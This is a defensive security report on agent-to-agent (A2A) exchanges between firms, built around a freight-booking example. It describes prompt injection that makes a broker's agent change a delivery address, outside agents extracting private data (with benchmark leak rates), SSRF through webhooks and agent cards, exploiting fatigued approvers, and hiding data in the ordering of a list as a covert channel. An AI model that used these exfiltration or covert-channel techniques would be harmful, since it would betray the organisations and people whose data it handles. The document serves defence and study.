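One permission might let the broker's agent change the delivery address, and another might let it waive the signature on delivery. Customers often need one of these changes. Whoever controls an agent with both permissions can have the goods left at an empty building and collect them.

All the methods above have trouble with this, because they mostly judge one action at a time. A fixed policy can forbid the combination, but only if someone anticipated it. Progent would block both actions if the task needed neither, but allow both if the task seemed to need them. Its model could withdraw one permission after the agent had used the other, but nothing guarantees that it will. Under AGNTCY's rules, a person might receive two requests an hour apart, each reasonable on its own. A payment mandate covers neither action, since neither involves a payment.

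The same problem arises when several agents hold one permission each. The IETF draft *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (June 2026) notes that if each agent in a group gets its authorization independently, nothing limits what the agents can do together. It proposes that the leading agent obtain authorization for the whole task, with an optional upper limit for the group. This would help with the shared budget of EUR 5,000, but it would not stop the theft if the group's limit allowed both the address change and the waiver.

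Banks have long dealt with this by separating duties, so that the person who enters a large payment cannot also approve it. The freight firms could do the same by letting the broker change an address and leaving signature waivers to the retailer. Someone still has to identify the dangerous pairs by checking all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that *n* permissions make. Twenty permissions make 190 pairs, which a person can review in an afternoon, but they also make 1,140 combinations of three. An agent that may read contracts and send messages can also leak the contracts, even if both permissions are narrow.

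### Narrow limits and repeated approvals

The narrower an agent's permissions, the more often it has to ask for new ones. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) proposes collecting all the permissions a job will need and asking the user for consent once, so that the agent does not have to stop at each step. But the agent then holds its most dangerous permission from the start. If it will need to make a payment on Friday, a hidden instruction it reads on Monday can already trigger one.

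Progent is designed to keep permissions narrow while rarely asking the user for approval. On AgentDojo, only 6 per cent of its policy updates needed approval, which Shi and colleagues consider a small burden. But the burden on a user depends on the number of requests. If a retailer had 200 shipments a week and each involved 20 updates, 6 per cent would mean 240 requests a week, or 48 every working day. The AgentDojo tests also allowed harmless read-only tools from the start, so a stricter policy might produce more requests.

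Someone who answers 48 similar questions a day may well start approving them out of habit. Progent's tests cover the two extremes, a reviewer who removes every inappropriate rule and one who approves everything. On AgentDojo their results differed by only one percentage point, but those attacks were not designed to exploit a tired reviewer. An attacker who knew that staff approved small customs fees without checking them could keep each false fee small.

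The retailer can reduce the number of questions by deciding some of them in advance. It might let the broker approve extra customs charges of up to EUR 500 per shipment, provided the total stays below EUR 5,000. It would then ask its own staff only about a higher total, a new payee or a new delivery address. Ordinary code can check all these conditions. The staff would get few enough requests to read each one, and a wrong answer to any of those could lose them the shipment.

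## Controlling what data leaves the organisation

The broker's agent can stay within every limit on its actions and still learn far more about the retailer than the shipment requires. Egress filtering addresses this by checking and restricting what data leaves an organisation's systems and where it goes.

The usual method is a list of permitted destinations. The retailer's network lets the purchasing agent connect to its twenty approved brokers and a few other services, and blocks every other address. Ordinary code enforces the list, which would have stopped the theft of payment details in Keysight's simulation.

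The list cannot protect data from the firms on it, which must include the broker. Messages to the broker are largely free text, so network controls cannot distinguish a delivery address from a paragraph of the retailer's contract with another carrier. The broker's agent may then pass the data to a customs firm or a model provider from computers that the retailer's list does not cover. The agent with false skills that Lotfi and colleagues describe needs no forbidden connection, because the client chooses to send it the data.

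### Ways out of an A2A exchange

Data can leave through more than the task message.

| Path | What can leave | Who chooses the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Task messages, including answers to questions | Anything the client's model has read | The client, using the address on the card |
| Request headers | Credentials and identifiers | The client, using the address on the card |
| Files inside a message | The whole file, including hidden details such as the author's name | The client, using the address on the card |
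| Links to files | The file, and often an access code in the link itself | Anyone who has the link can open it |
| Card fetches | The client's network address and its interest in that agent | The client or a registry |
| Key fetches | The client's network address | The card, if the client follows its "jku" address |
| Links in returned results | The client's network address, and any data in the link | The remote agent |
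| Webhook notifications | The task's state, messages and artifacts | The client |

A webhook is the web address to which a remote agent sends updates on a long task. These updates carry data out of the broker's systems rather than the retailer's, so both firms need egress controls. The controls must also cover an agent's other tools, such as email, even though these tools are not part of A2A.

### Webhooks and links to the wrong place

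In several of these paths, one party supplies an address and the other sends a request to it. An attacker can use this to reach machines that are closed to outsiders, an attack known as server-side request forgery (SSRF). With a webhook, it works as follows:

1. A hostile customer logs in to the broker's server and starts an ordinary task.
2. It registers a webhook address that leads to a machine inside the broker's own network.
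3. When the task changes state, the broker's server sends an update to that machine.
4. The machine may accept the request because it comes from inside the network.

The customer may never see the reply, but the request can still trigger an action, and differences in timing can reveal which internal machines exist.

An agent card can do the same to a client. In version 0.3.25 of the A2A project's Python kit, the client sent its requests to whatever address the card contained, without checking it. A hostile card could therefore direct the purchasing agent's requests to machines inside the retailer's network. *Security Fix*, amit-raut's proposal for the kit, rates this flaw 9.1 out of 10 and also covers the context problem. A link in an artifact carries the same risk as a hostile card if the purchasing agent opens it automatically.

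The A2A specification recommends that servers reject webhook addresses that are private or lead back to the server itself, and use a list of permitted addresses where appropriate. It requires validation of links to files in messages. The task description *Prepare URL validation infrastructure for agent card and webhook SSRF protection* (ishymko) proposes shared code in the Python kit for checking agent card and webhook addresses. The Rust library *a2a-protocol-server 0.5.0* already rejects private webhook addresses.

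These checks are easy to get wrong. A domain name can resolve to a public address during the check and to a private one a moment later, and a public server can redirect the request to a private address. The software therefore has to check the address it actually connects to, and check again after every redirect. The specification gives numeric ranges only in the older IPv4 format, so developers have to add the IPv6 equivalents, as amit-raut's proposal does.

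Checking that a webhook address is not private does not protect third parties. According to Svix's *a2a push notifications*, A2A has no handshake to show that a client owns the webhook address it registers, so a hostile client can point an agent at someone else's server. In such a handshake, the broker's server would send a random number to the new address and wait for the owner to return it before sending anything else. Svix sells webhook software, but Lotfi and colleagues also list this gap among their eleven findings.

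### Gateways

A gateway is a server through which a company routes its agents' traffic. As well as checking destinations, it can use the standard structure of A2A requests to block files, limit message size, remove links from results and refuse webhook addresses the company has not approved. It also keeps one log of which agent contacted whom, which is useful when a broker turns out to have been compromised.

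The retailer has to make sure its agents have no other route to the internet. For instance, an agent that runs on a software vendor's platform may never use the retailer's network.

Encryption also limits what a gateway can inspect. TLS hides a message from everything between the two ends of a connection, so a gateway can read the message only if it is one of those ends. The purchasing agent therefore connects to the gateway, which decrypts the message, inspects it and opens a second connection to the broker. If the broker identifies its customers by their certificates, the gateway also needs the retailer's private key. Even then, it cannot read text that the sender encrypted separately. The A2A specification recommends such encryption for sensitive credentials that pass through several agents, so a gateway that blocked all unreadable content would also block credentials protected in this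 way.

Full logs can also leak, and they collect the company's sensitive messages in one place. The specification forbids credentials and personal data in logs unless they are necessary and properly protected. The retailer could log only the recipient, size and hash of each message. An investigator could then confirm that a particular document left, but could not determine what an unknown message contained.

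### Scanning for secrets and personal data

A content scanner searches outgoing messages for material that should stay inside the organisation. It can look for patterns, such as the opening characters of a cloud provider's access keys, or for exact values from the customer database. Patterns cause false alarms. For example, the last digit of a payment card number is a check digit, and about one in ten random numbers passes the check. If the retailer sent 2,000 random 16-digit shipping references a week, about 200 would pass.

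*Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) used exact matching to measure what models copy from a local record into an A2A message. Four models each read invented customer records through MCP, then decided whether to send a message to a remote agent or stop. They were instructed not to send confidential, internal or sensitive content without authorisation. The same ten records appeared with a confidential heading, with no heading and with the heading "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE". The table shows how many of the 40 trials in each case produced a message containing at least one of six values, such as the customer's name or account number.

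| Model | Confidential | No heading | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every message Claude Sonnet 5 sent contained at least one value, so the heading mainly affected whether it sent a message at all. GPT-5.6 Luna sent a message in at least 90 per cent of trials under every heading, but copied values only from records marked as public. The counts without a heading are too low to show whether a confidential heading helps. Each count also comes from ten records tried four times each, so the 40 trials are not independent.

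The "OK to share" heading is ordinary text in the record, and a model can reasonably treat it as permission. An employee's mistake or an attacker who can edit the record might therefore cause the model to release the record's contents. Mahapatra did not test forged headings.

Of the 58 messages that contained a value, only one contained the secret credential in the record, so a scanner that looked only for secrets would have missed the other 57. Exact matching also misses paraphrase, and Mahapatra warns that a count of zero does not mean that no information left the organisation. A language model could recognise some paraphrases but would also make mistakes.

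### Sending only the fields a task needs

A scanner has to recognise sensitive data after a model has written the message. With *data minimisation*, the retailer sends only what the task needs and, where possible, keeps the rest from the model too. The retailer might divide the order in the freight example as follows, although real customs requirements are longer and vary by country.

| Field in the order | Broker, for a quote | Broker, for the booking | Customs agent |
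|---|---|---|---|
| Places of collection and delivery | Postcodes | Full addresses | Full addresses |
| Weight and size | Both | Both | Weight |
| Goods | General type and any hazard | General type and any hazard | Exact description and tariff code |
| Deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contact person for delivery | No | Name and phone number | No |
| Value and country of origin | No | No | Yes |
| Retailer's customs registration number | No | No | Yes |
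| Spending limit | No | No | No |
| Retail price and profit margin | No | No | No |

The broker can quote a price without knowing the limit of EUR 5,000. Ordinary code at the retailer can compare the quote with the limit, then authorise the quoted price plus a fixed allowance for customs charges. This prevents the broker from setting its price just below the limit.

The customs data are harder to protect because the retailer deals only with the broker, so the value of the goods normally passes through the broker. The retailer could encrypt this value for the customs firm or let the firm collect the invoice from the retailer's server. Either way, the retailer has to know which customs firm the broker has chosen and how to identify that firm.

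If ordinary code copies these fields from the order database into a fixed form, the model cannot add anything to them. But if the broker's agent asks a question that the form does not cover, such as whether the goods can travel in two loads, a model has to decide how much information to disclose.

### What assistants reveal in conversation

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) measures how well models make that decision. In its benchmark, an assistant with access to a user's emails, calendar and financial and medical records plans a trip, buys insurance or looks for a home. The assistant negotiates with an outside agent that represents the service provider. The users and their data are invented. In 611 of the 864 attacks, the outside agent tries to extract private data, and in the other 253 it tries to make the assistant take a harmful action or choose something the user did not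 want. It gives a plausible reason for each request, usually after the two agents have made progress on the task.

In the travel tests, the success rate of the privacy attacks ranged from 28 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash to 89 per cent against GPT-5. These models date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the exact rates for current models.

Data that the outside agent needed in some form were most at risk. In the insurance tests, Claude Sonnet 4 gave away excessive detail in 94 per cent of attacks on such data. It leaked 83 per cent of the data that were related to the task but unnecessary, and 58 per cent of the unrelated data. Health data leaked in 96 per cent of attacks during insurance purchases but in 50 per cent during home purchases. A freight broker would likewise find it easier to extract data about the goods than about the retailer's staff.

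Gomaa and colleagues conclude that stronger models leak more, but the relationship is loose. GPT-5 fits the pattern, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 produced better travel plans than Gemini 2.5 Pro and leaked less. Claude Haiku 3.5 leaked in only 33 per cent of attacks, but it also completed only 65 per cent of the plan's parts, so it may have had fewer chances to reveal information.

### Two firewalls between the agents

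*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence against the same attacks, using one filter for the user's data and another for the outside agent's messages.

The data filter is a language model that sits between the user's records and the assistant. It follows written rules for each kind of task and makes details less precise. For a travel booking, it might change a home address to "the Paris area" and an exact age to "adult". It never receives the outside agent's messages, so the outside agent cannot manipulate it into revealing more.

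The message filter uses a language model to reduce the outside agent's text to fixed fields, then ordinary code to delete any field or value the format does not allow. Names become labels such as "hotel_3", so nobody can hide an instruction in a hotel's name. A request for the user's prescriptions does not get through because the travel format has no field for it.

The next table gives results for the travel tests. Coverage is the share of the plan's required parts that the assistant completed during the privacy attacks.

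| Model | Successful privacy attacks, before and after | Successful security attacks, before and after | Coverage, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% → 7.8% | 55.3% → 3.3% | 96.6% → 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% → 9.2% | 32.6% → 2.3% | 90.5% → 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% → 7.3% | 4.4% → 1.1% | 95.2% → 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% → 8.1% | 19.0% → 1.2% | 83.1% → 96.2% |

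Usefulness fell most for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost about four percentage points of coverage. Two models covered more of the plan with the filters than without them, perhaps because they had less irrelevant text to read. But travel was one of the easier subjects to protect. Across all three subjects, privacy attacks against the protected Claude Sonnet 4 still succeeded 16.8 per cent of the time.

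Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested each filter alone with GPT-5. The data filter reduced the success rate of privacy attacks from 88.5 to 29.3 per cent, and the message filter reduced it to 20.7 per cent. Filtering incoming messages therefore protected privacy at least as well as limiting the data the assistant could see. An assistant that never receives a persuasive request for private data is less likely to reveal it.

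The researchers compared their system with an adaptation of AirGapAgent, an earlier defence in which a model either shares a piece of data in full or withholds it. Privacy attacks succeeded 67.3 per cent of the time against that defence and 5.5 per cent of the time against the two filters. This gap overstates the value of reducing detail, because AirGapAgent had no filter for incoming messages. The comparison also used the two invented users whose conversations the researchers had used to write the rules. The 29.3 per cent success rate against the data filter alone is a fairer comparison, although it covers all four users. It still supports reducing detail over either sharing data in full or withholding it.

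Most of the remaining privacy leaks came from rules that allowed too much detail, such as an exact amount where a range would have been enough. Others came from permitted fields whose free text contained private details, which could also happen with a "special instructions" field in a freight order. Someone would have to review the rules and keep them up to date, as companies already do for network firewalls.

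The attacks were also the same with and without the filters, so the results do not show how well the defence would resist an attacker who had studied it.

### Information-flow control

A different approach attaches a label to each piece of data and lets ordinary code decide where the data may go. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of parties that may read *x*. A message *m* made from *x*₁ to *x*ₙ may then go only to parties that may read all of them:

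*R*(*m*) = *R*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*ₙ).

Suppose the retailer, the broker and the customs agent may read the delivery address, but only the retailer and the customs agent may read the value of the goods. A message that uses both may go to the customs agent but not to the broker. Rewording the message does not change its label, because the label depends on where the information came from. The labels are kept outside the text that the model reads, so a false heading such as "OK to share" cannot change them.

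A model may use anything it has read in what it writes. Once the purchasing agent's model has read a confidential contract, the system has to assume that everything the model writes afterwards contains part of the contract, and soon the model cannot send anything to anyone.

Two systems from 2025 reduce this problem by keeping data away from the model that plans the work. In CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks the rules before each tool call. FIDES, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness, and can let the planning model pass on a value without reading it.

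The CaMeL paper reports that the system completed 77 per cent of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for Progent, while an unprotected system completed 84 per cent. That is a small reduction in exchange for rules that a persuasive message cannot override, but AgentDojo does not test long conversations between agents with different owners.

Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that such systems fit those conversations poorly because they depend on the agent planning its work from trusted sources, such as the user's request, whereas an agent that negotiates has to react to what the other side says. This is a strong objection for open-ended work, but a freight booking is more predictable. The retailer's program could let the broker ask about a fixed list of fields, and could refer any other question to a person.

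Someone also has to decide when a label may change. If the whole order is labelled confidential, the broker cannot receive even the weight of the pallets until a rule releases it, so the retailer still has to work out which fields each firm needs. The labels also stop working outside the retailer's systems. After the broker receives the delivery address, only the broker's own software and its contract with the retailer limit where the address goes next.

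### Leaks that look harmless

An attacker who controls the purchasing agent can hide data in a message that contains only permitted fields. If the agent lists ten pallets, it can arrange them in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. Each arrangement can stand for a different number, so an accomplice at the broker who knows the scheme could work out a figure such as the price the retailer pays its supplier. A scanner would find nothing, because every pallet on the list is real. The retailer can close this channel by having ordinary software sort the list, but spelling, timing and word choice can also carry hidden data.

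Details that are harmless on their own can also be revealing when combined. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that their data filter treats each field separately, so a region, a family's size and an allergy might together identify one person. In freight, a competitor could use a postcode, a type of goods and a delivery date to work out where the retailer plans to open its next shop.

An honest agent can give away a secret through its answers alone. Suppose the broker's agent knows only that the retailer's limit is below EUR 8,000, and asks the purchasing agent whether it would accept various provisional prices. The purchasing agent answers yes to EUR 4,000, no to 6,000, yes to 5,000, and no to 5,500, 5,250 and 5,125. After six answers, the broker knows that the limit is between EUR 5,000 and EUR 5,125, although no message stated it.

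A filter that judges one message at a time cannot stop this, since each answer is an ordinary part of a negotiation. The retailer's software would have to limit how many such answers it gives over the whole conversation. For a standard shipment, it could refuse to discuss provisional prices at all and ask several brokers for one binding quote each. A broker would then learn little more than whether it had won the booking.

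## Revocation, audit and responsibility across organisations

Suppose the broker's staff discover at noon on Wednesday that an intruder controls the server running their agent. The retailer has a shipment under way. If the broker's key, certificate and login are all genuine, the retailer's identity checks will keep succeeding until someone intervenes.

### What has to stop, and who can stop it

The retailer should first revoke the tokens it gave the broker's agent for its own document store and payment service. The intruder can use them directly, and the retailer can revoke them without anyone's help. Other firms control much of the rest.

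| What remains active | Who can stop it | How long it can last otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's stored copy of the broker's card | The retailer | Until the copy expires |
| Tokens for the retailer's systems | The retailer | Until they expire |
| The broker's token for the customs firm | The customs firm | Until it expires |
| The customs agent's open stream to the broker | The customs firm | Until the task ends or the connection drops |
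| Webhook notifications from the customs agent to the broker | The customs firm | Until the task ends |
| The retailer's signed mandate for the filing | The customs firm, once the retailer has told it | Until the mandate ends on Friday |
| Work the broker has passed on | The customs firm and the carrier | Until they finish it |
| The broker's messages in the purchasing agent's history | The retailer | As long as the retailer keeps the history |

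Fetching the broker's card again does not help while the intruder controls the server. Stored copies of the card can also remain wrong after the broker has recovered. *A2A agent cards*, a guide for web developers from specification.website, describes an hour as a reasonable time to keep a card. If the intruder put a false address in the card and the broker corrects it at 15:00, a customer that fetched the card at 14:59 may keep sending orders to the false address until 15:59.

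Work that one agent has already passed to another is the hardest to stop. The retailer can send a cancellation, but it goes to the agent that the intruder controls. The customs agent tracks its work under a different task identifier and should refuse a cancellation from an unknown sender. Someone at the retailer therefore has to phone the customs firm, if the retailer knows which firm it is. Agent cards have no field for an emergency contact.

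### Streams and webhooks that outlive a token

Revoking the broker's token at the customs firm may not stop data from reaching the intruder. A2A servers must authenticate every request, but a stream is a single request that stays open. If the broker's agent opened a stream at 11:50 and the customs firm revokes the token at 12:10, the customs agent can keep sending updates, including a copy of the declaration with the value of the goods. Lotfi and colleagues list this leakage after revocation among their eleven findings. Under the A2A specification, servers close a stream when the task ends, but they are not required to close it when the client loses access.

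Lotfi and colleagues did not measure how long such streams last on real servers. A2A sets no time limit on a task that is waiting for authorisation and recommends keeping streams open during the wait, so a stalled filing could in theory leak for days. A dropped connection would end the leak, because the intruder needs a valid token to subscribe again.

Webhook notifications can continue after a connection drops because the customs agent opens a new connection for each update. The agent keeps the registered address until the task ends or someone deletes it. Revoking the broker's token does not delete the address, and it prevents the broker's staff from deleting it through A2A, because that request needs a valid login. The customs firm should therefore close the broker's streams and delete its webhook addresses in the same operation that revokes the token.

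### Expiry, status checks and shared signals

The simplest protection is a short-lived token. King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026) recommend lifetimes of minutes to hours in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, a draft submitted to the IETF. They also advise servers to tolerate clock differences of about five minutes, so a one-hour token issued at 11:59 could work until 13:04.

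To stop a token sooner, its issuer can publish a revocation list, which is a signed list of cancelled credentials, or answer queries about one credential at a time. Servers usually store the answer for a while. If *L* is the token's remaining lifetime, *δ* the clock tolerance and *C* the longest time a server relies on a stored answer, a revoked token works for at most

min(*L* + *δ*, *C*).

With a check every five minutes, a revocation at noon takes effect by 12:05.

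Neither method helps before someone discovers the intrusion. King and colleagues recommend renewing credentials automatically once half to three quarters of their lifetime has passed, so an intruder on the broker's server would keep receiving new ones. The Drift attackers used stolen tokens for at least ten days before anyone revoked them.

Servers also need a rule for when they cannot reach the issuer. Another IETF draft, *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026), requires them to refuse the request. King and colleagues would let low-risk services accept it, log it and check later. Trujillo's rule is safer, but it lets anyone who can disable the issuer's server halt the freight. The customs firm could reasonably refuse new filings during an outage while still answering questions about a shipment's progress.

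Trujillo's draft also lets one company cancel a partner's access without the partner's cooperation. Each certificate contains the identifier of the agreement that permits it, so the issuing company can find and revoke all the certificates under that agreement. Trujillo designed this for companies that start agents from each other's approved templates, but the retailer could label its tokens for the broker in the same way. The retailer still could not cancel the broker's account at the customs firm. Certificates last at most seven days, and preferably no more than one, which limits the harm if a server misses a revocation. The draft lists only Trujillo's own implementations.

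With revocation lists and status queries, the customs firm learns of the problem only at its next check. *Shared signals* are signed security notices that one company sends to others as soon as something happens. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for exchanging them, with companion event types such as ended sessions and changed credentials. The broker could use it to warn the retailer and the customs firm within seconds if both had already subscribed and programmed their systems to react. But the broker still decides when to send the notice, and it may want to consult its lawyers first if it has just found an intruder.

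### Reconstructing what happened

Once the retailer has cut off the intruder, it needs to find out what happened to its order. Each server generates its own task identifiers, so the retailer may know the job as B-17 and the customs firm as C-903. Only the broker's records connect the two identifiers, and the intruder may have altered those records.

Ghumare advises developers to record task and context identifiers from the start, because each layer of agents, gateways and tools keeps its own log. Companies also need a shared identifier. The retailer could create a random reference for the order and ask every firm in the chain to record it and pass it on. This would help investigators find the right records, but it would prove nothing by itself, since anyone who sees the reference can copy it.

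King and colleagues want each log entry to include the time, the agent, its principal, the delegation chain, the requested action, the decision, and the policy behind that decision. Trujillo requires each organisation to keep its own audit trail and to include refused requests, because a series of refusals may reveal an attempted attack.

Both drafts also deal with tampering. In Trujillo's format, every entry *e*ₙ has a hash that also covers the hash before it:

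*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the later ones. But computing a hash requires no secret key, so an intruder who controls the whole log could rewrite an entry and recalculate its hash and all the later ones. If the broker sent its latest hash to its customers every hour, they could prove that an entry had been rewritten, unless it was added after the last hash they received.

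A *signed receipt* would give the retailer evidence from outside the broker's systems. After filing the declaration, the customs agent would sign a short statement with the retailer's reference, a hash of the request, the declaration number and the time. The broker's agent would pass it up the chain, and the retailer would check it with the customs firm's public key. The broker could withhold the receipt but not alter it. A2A defines signatures only for agent cards, so the firms would have to agree on a receipt format.

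A gateway can accidentally destroy this evidence. If the retailer's gateway removes a link from a signed document, the signature no longer matches the text. King and colleagues therefore require that an intermediary adding its own signature also preserve evidence of the original one. The gateway could store the original where no model reads it and pass on the cleaned version.

### Where a result came from

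A receipt shows that the customs firm filed a declaration, but some results need different evidence. If the broker's agent reports that EUR 3,800 is the lowest price, the retailer may want to know which carriers it asked, when they answered and which rate sheet it used. Such information about a result's origin is called its *provenance*.

Schifter writes for the Agentic AI Foundation that the biggest gap Eon, the cloud data company, found in A2A was missing provenance. For example, a second person could not check the answer "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" from the text alone. Eon's engineers wrote an extension called DataContext that returns provenance along with the answer. Another company's agent can use it only if a developer has written code for it, because A2A has no registry that explains what each extension means. Schifter would like the A2A project to create one.

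Eon mostly controls both ends of these exchanges, but between the retailer and the broker, provenance is another claim by the remote agent, and the intruder could falsify it. Quotes signed by the carriers would be stronger evidence, because after the intrusion the retailer could tell which prices were genuine and which it had to check again.

### Proving what an agent did and why

Suppose the carrier received a signed request at 11:40 to change the delivery address. The signature proves that someone with access to the broker's key sent those exact words, but not whether the intruder, a hidden instruction or a mistake by the model caused the request.

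An investigator needs the text the model had read, the tool calls it made, and the version and instructions in use at the time. The retailer receives none of this over A2A, so its contract must require the broker to keep these records and produce them after an incident.

Even complete records may not show why the model changed the address, because a model's written explanation of its choice can leave out what influenced it. The investigator could run the model several times each with and without the suspicious text. If the address changed only when the text was present, that would be good evidence of prompt injection, though not proof of what happened at 11:40.

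### Who answers for the loss

An AI agent cannot pay damages, so any loss falls on the companies involved. If thieves collect goods worth EUR 60,000 from the false address, the retailer will normally claim against the broker, the only company it has a contract with. The broker may then claim against its own suppliers. Freight contracts commonly cap liability, often by weight, so even a successful claim could leave most of the retailer's loss uncovered.

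The contract should therefore specify who bears the loss when a request has a valid signature but nobody authorised it. It should also make the broker responsible for its subcontractors and set a deadline for reporting an intrusion, perhaps one hour. A signed mandate that covers only a customs filing can also help the retailer show that it never authorised a change of address. The carrier may still be able to rely on the broker's request, depending on national law, because many legal systems protect a firm that reasonably believed an agent had authority.

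The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has imposed further duties on banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers the cargo insurer but not the retailer. A financial firm remains fully responsible for its legal obligations when it uses an outside technology service. It must have a written contract and keep a register of such contracts. For critical or important functions, the contract must also give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and specify whether the supplier may subcontract.

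DORA does not mention AI agents. It covers digital services that a supplier provides "on an ongoing basis", which fits an agent the insurer uses every day. It is less clear whether DORA covers a single call to an agent that the insurer's software has just found. If it does, the insurer would have almost no time to negotiate the required contract before the call.

| Rule or proposal | Whom it binds | Does it name agents? |
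|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | No, it applies by extension to agents supplied as a digital service |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Firms that handle personal data under EU law | No, it applies by extension to data that agents handle |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999) | Parties that agree to deal electronically, in most US states | Yes, it covers "electronic agents" |
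| UN Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) | Nobody, until a country enacts it | It covers "automated systems" |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Nobody | Yes |
| The drafts by King and colleagues and by Trujillo | Nobody | Yes |

The GDPR applies to the retailer's handling of an order if the order contains a contact person's name and phone number. If the broker handles these details only on the retailer's behalf, it needs the retailer's authorisation to pass them to a subcontractor, and it remains liable to the retailer for what the subcontractor does. The retailer generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

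Lawmakers considered automated dealings long before language models. Under the US act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Under the UN model law, an automated system's actions count as those of the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed on another method. Both rules help to establish that a booking is binding, but they do not divide the loss between a retailer and a broker after an intrusion.

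Official work had not filled this gap by December 2026. NIST's agent identity project was still at the concept stage in November, and its guidance would be voluntary for private companies. Neither IETF draft has the status of a standard, since anyone can submit one, and the draft by King and colleagues expired in September. A court could still treat such documents as evidence of careful practice, but for now the retailer's best protection is its own contract.

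### Approved partners or open discovery

A list of approved partners would not have kept the intruder out, because the broker was on it. The list is valuable because the retailer arranged a contract, a verified key, a phone number and rules for incidents beforehand. Revocation also works better against known companies. A banned agent can return under a new domain for a few euros, but a freight company cannot easily replace its licence, staff and reputation.

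The list also has drawbacks. Staff have to vet each broker and keep its details current. New and small brokers may never be considered, and a retailer with only one approved broker for a route has no alternative at noon on Wednesday. With open discovery, the purchasing agent could look for a replacement within minutes and compare prices from firms the staff have never heard of. Another benefit is that Eon's customers can connect an agent they built themselves by entering a web address and credentials, without waiting for Eon to write code.

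Whether vetting a partner is worth the cost depends largely on how often the retailer will use it. If vetting costs EUR 400 in staff time and the new broker saves EUR 40 per shipment, the retailer recovers the cost after ten shipments. For a route it uses once a year, that would take ten years, so open discovery looks much more attractive. But a broker that expects only one order also has less to lose by cheating.

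A company can combine the two approaches. Eon has a switch that determines whether its assistant may select a connected agent itself or use one only when a user names it. The retailer could similarly let its purchasing agent request quotes from unknown brokers, revealing only postcodes, weight and the general type of goods, and reading only fixed fields in the replies. Before the agent could book with a new broker, a person would have to check the company and sign a contract. The retailer should also approve at least two brokers for each important route, so that in an emergency its agent can switch to the second instead of trusting an unknown one.
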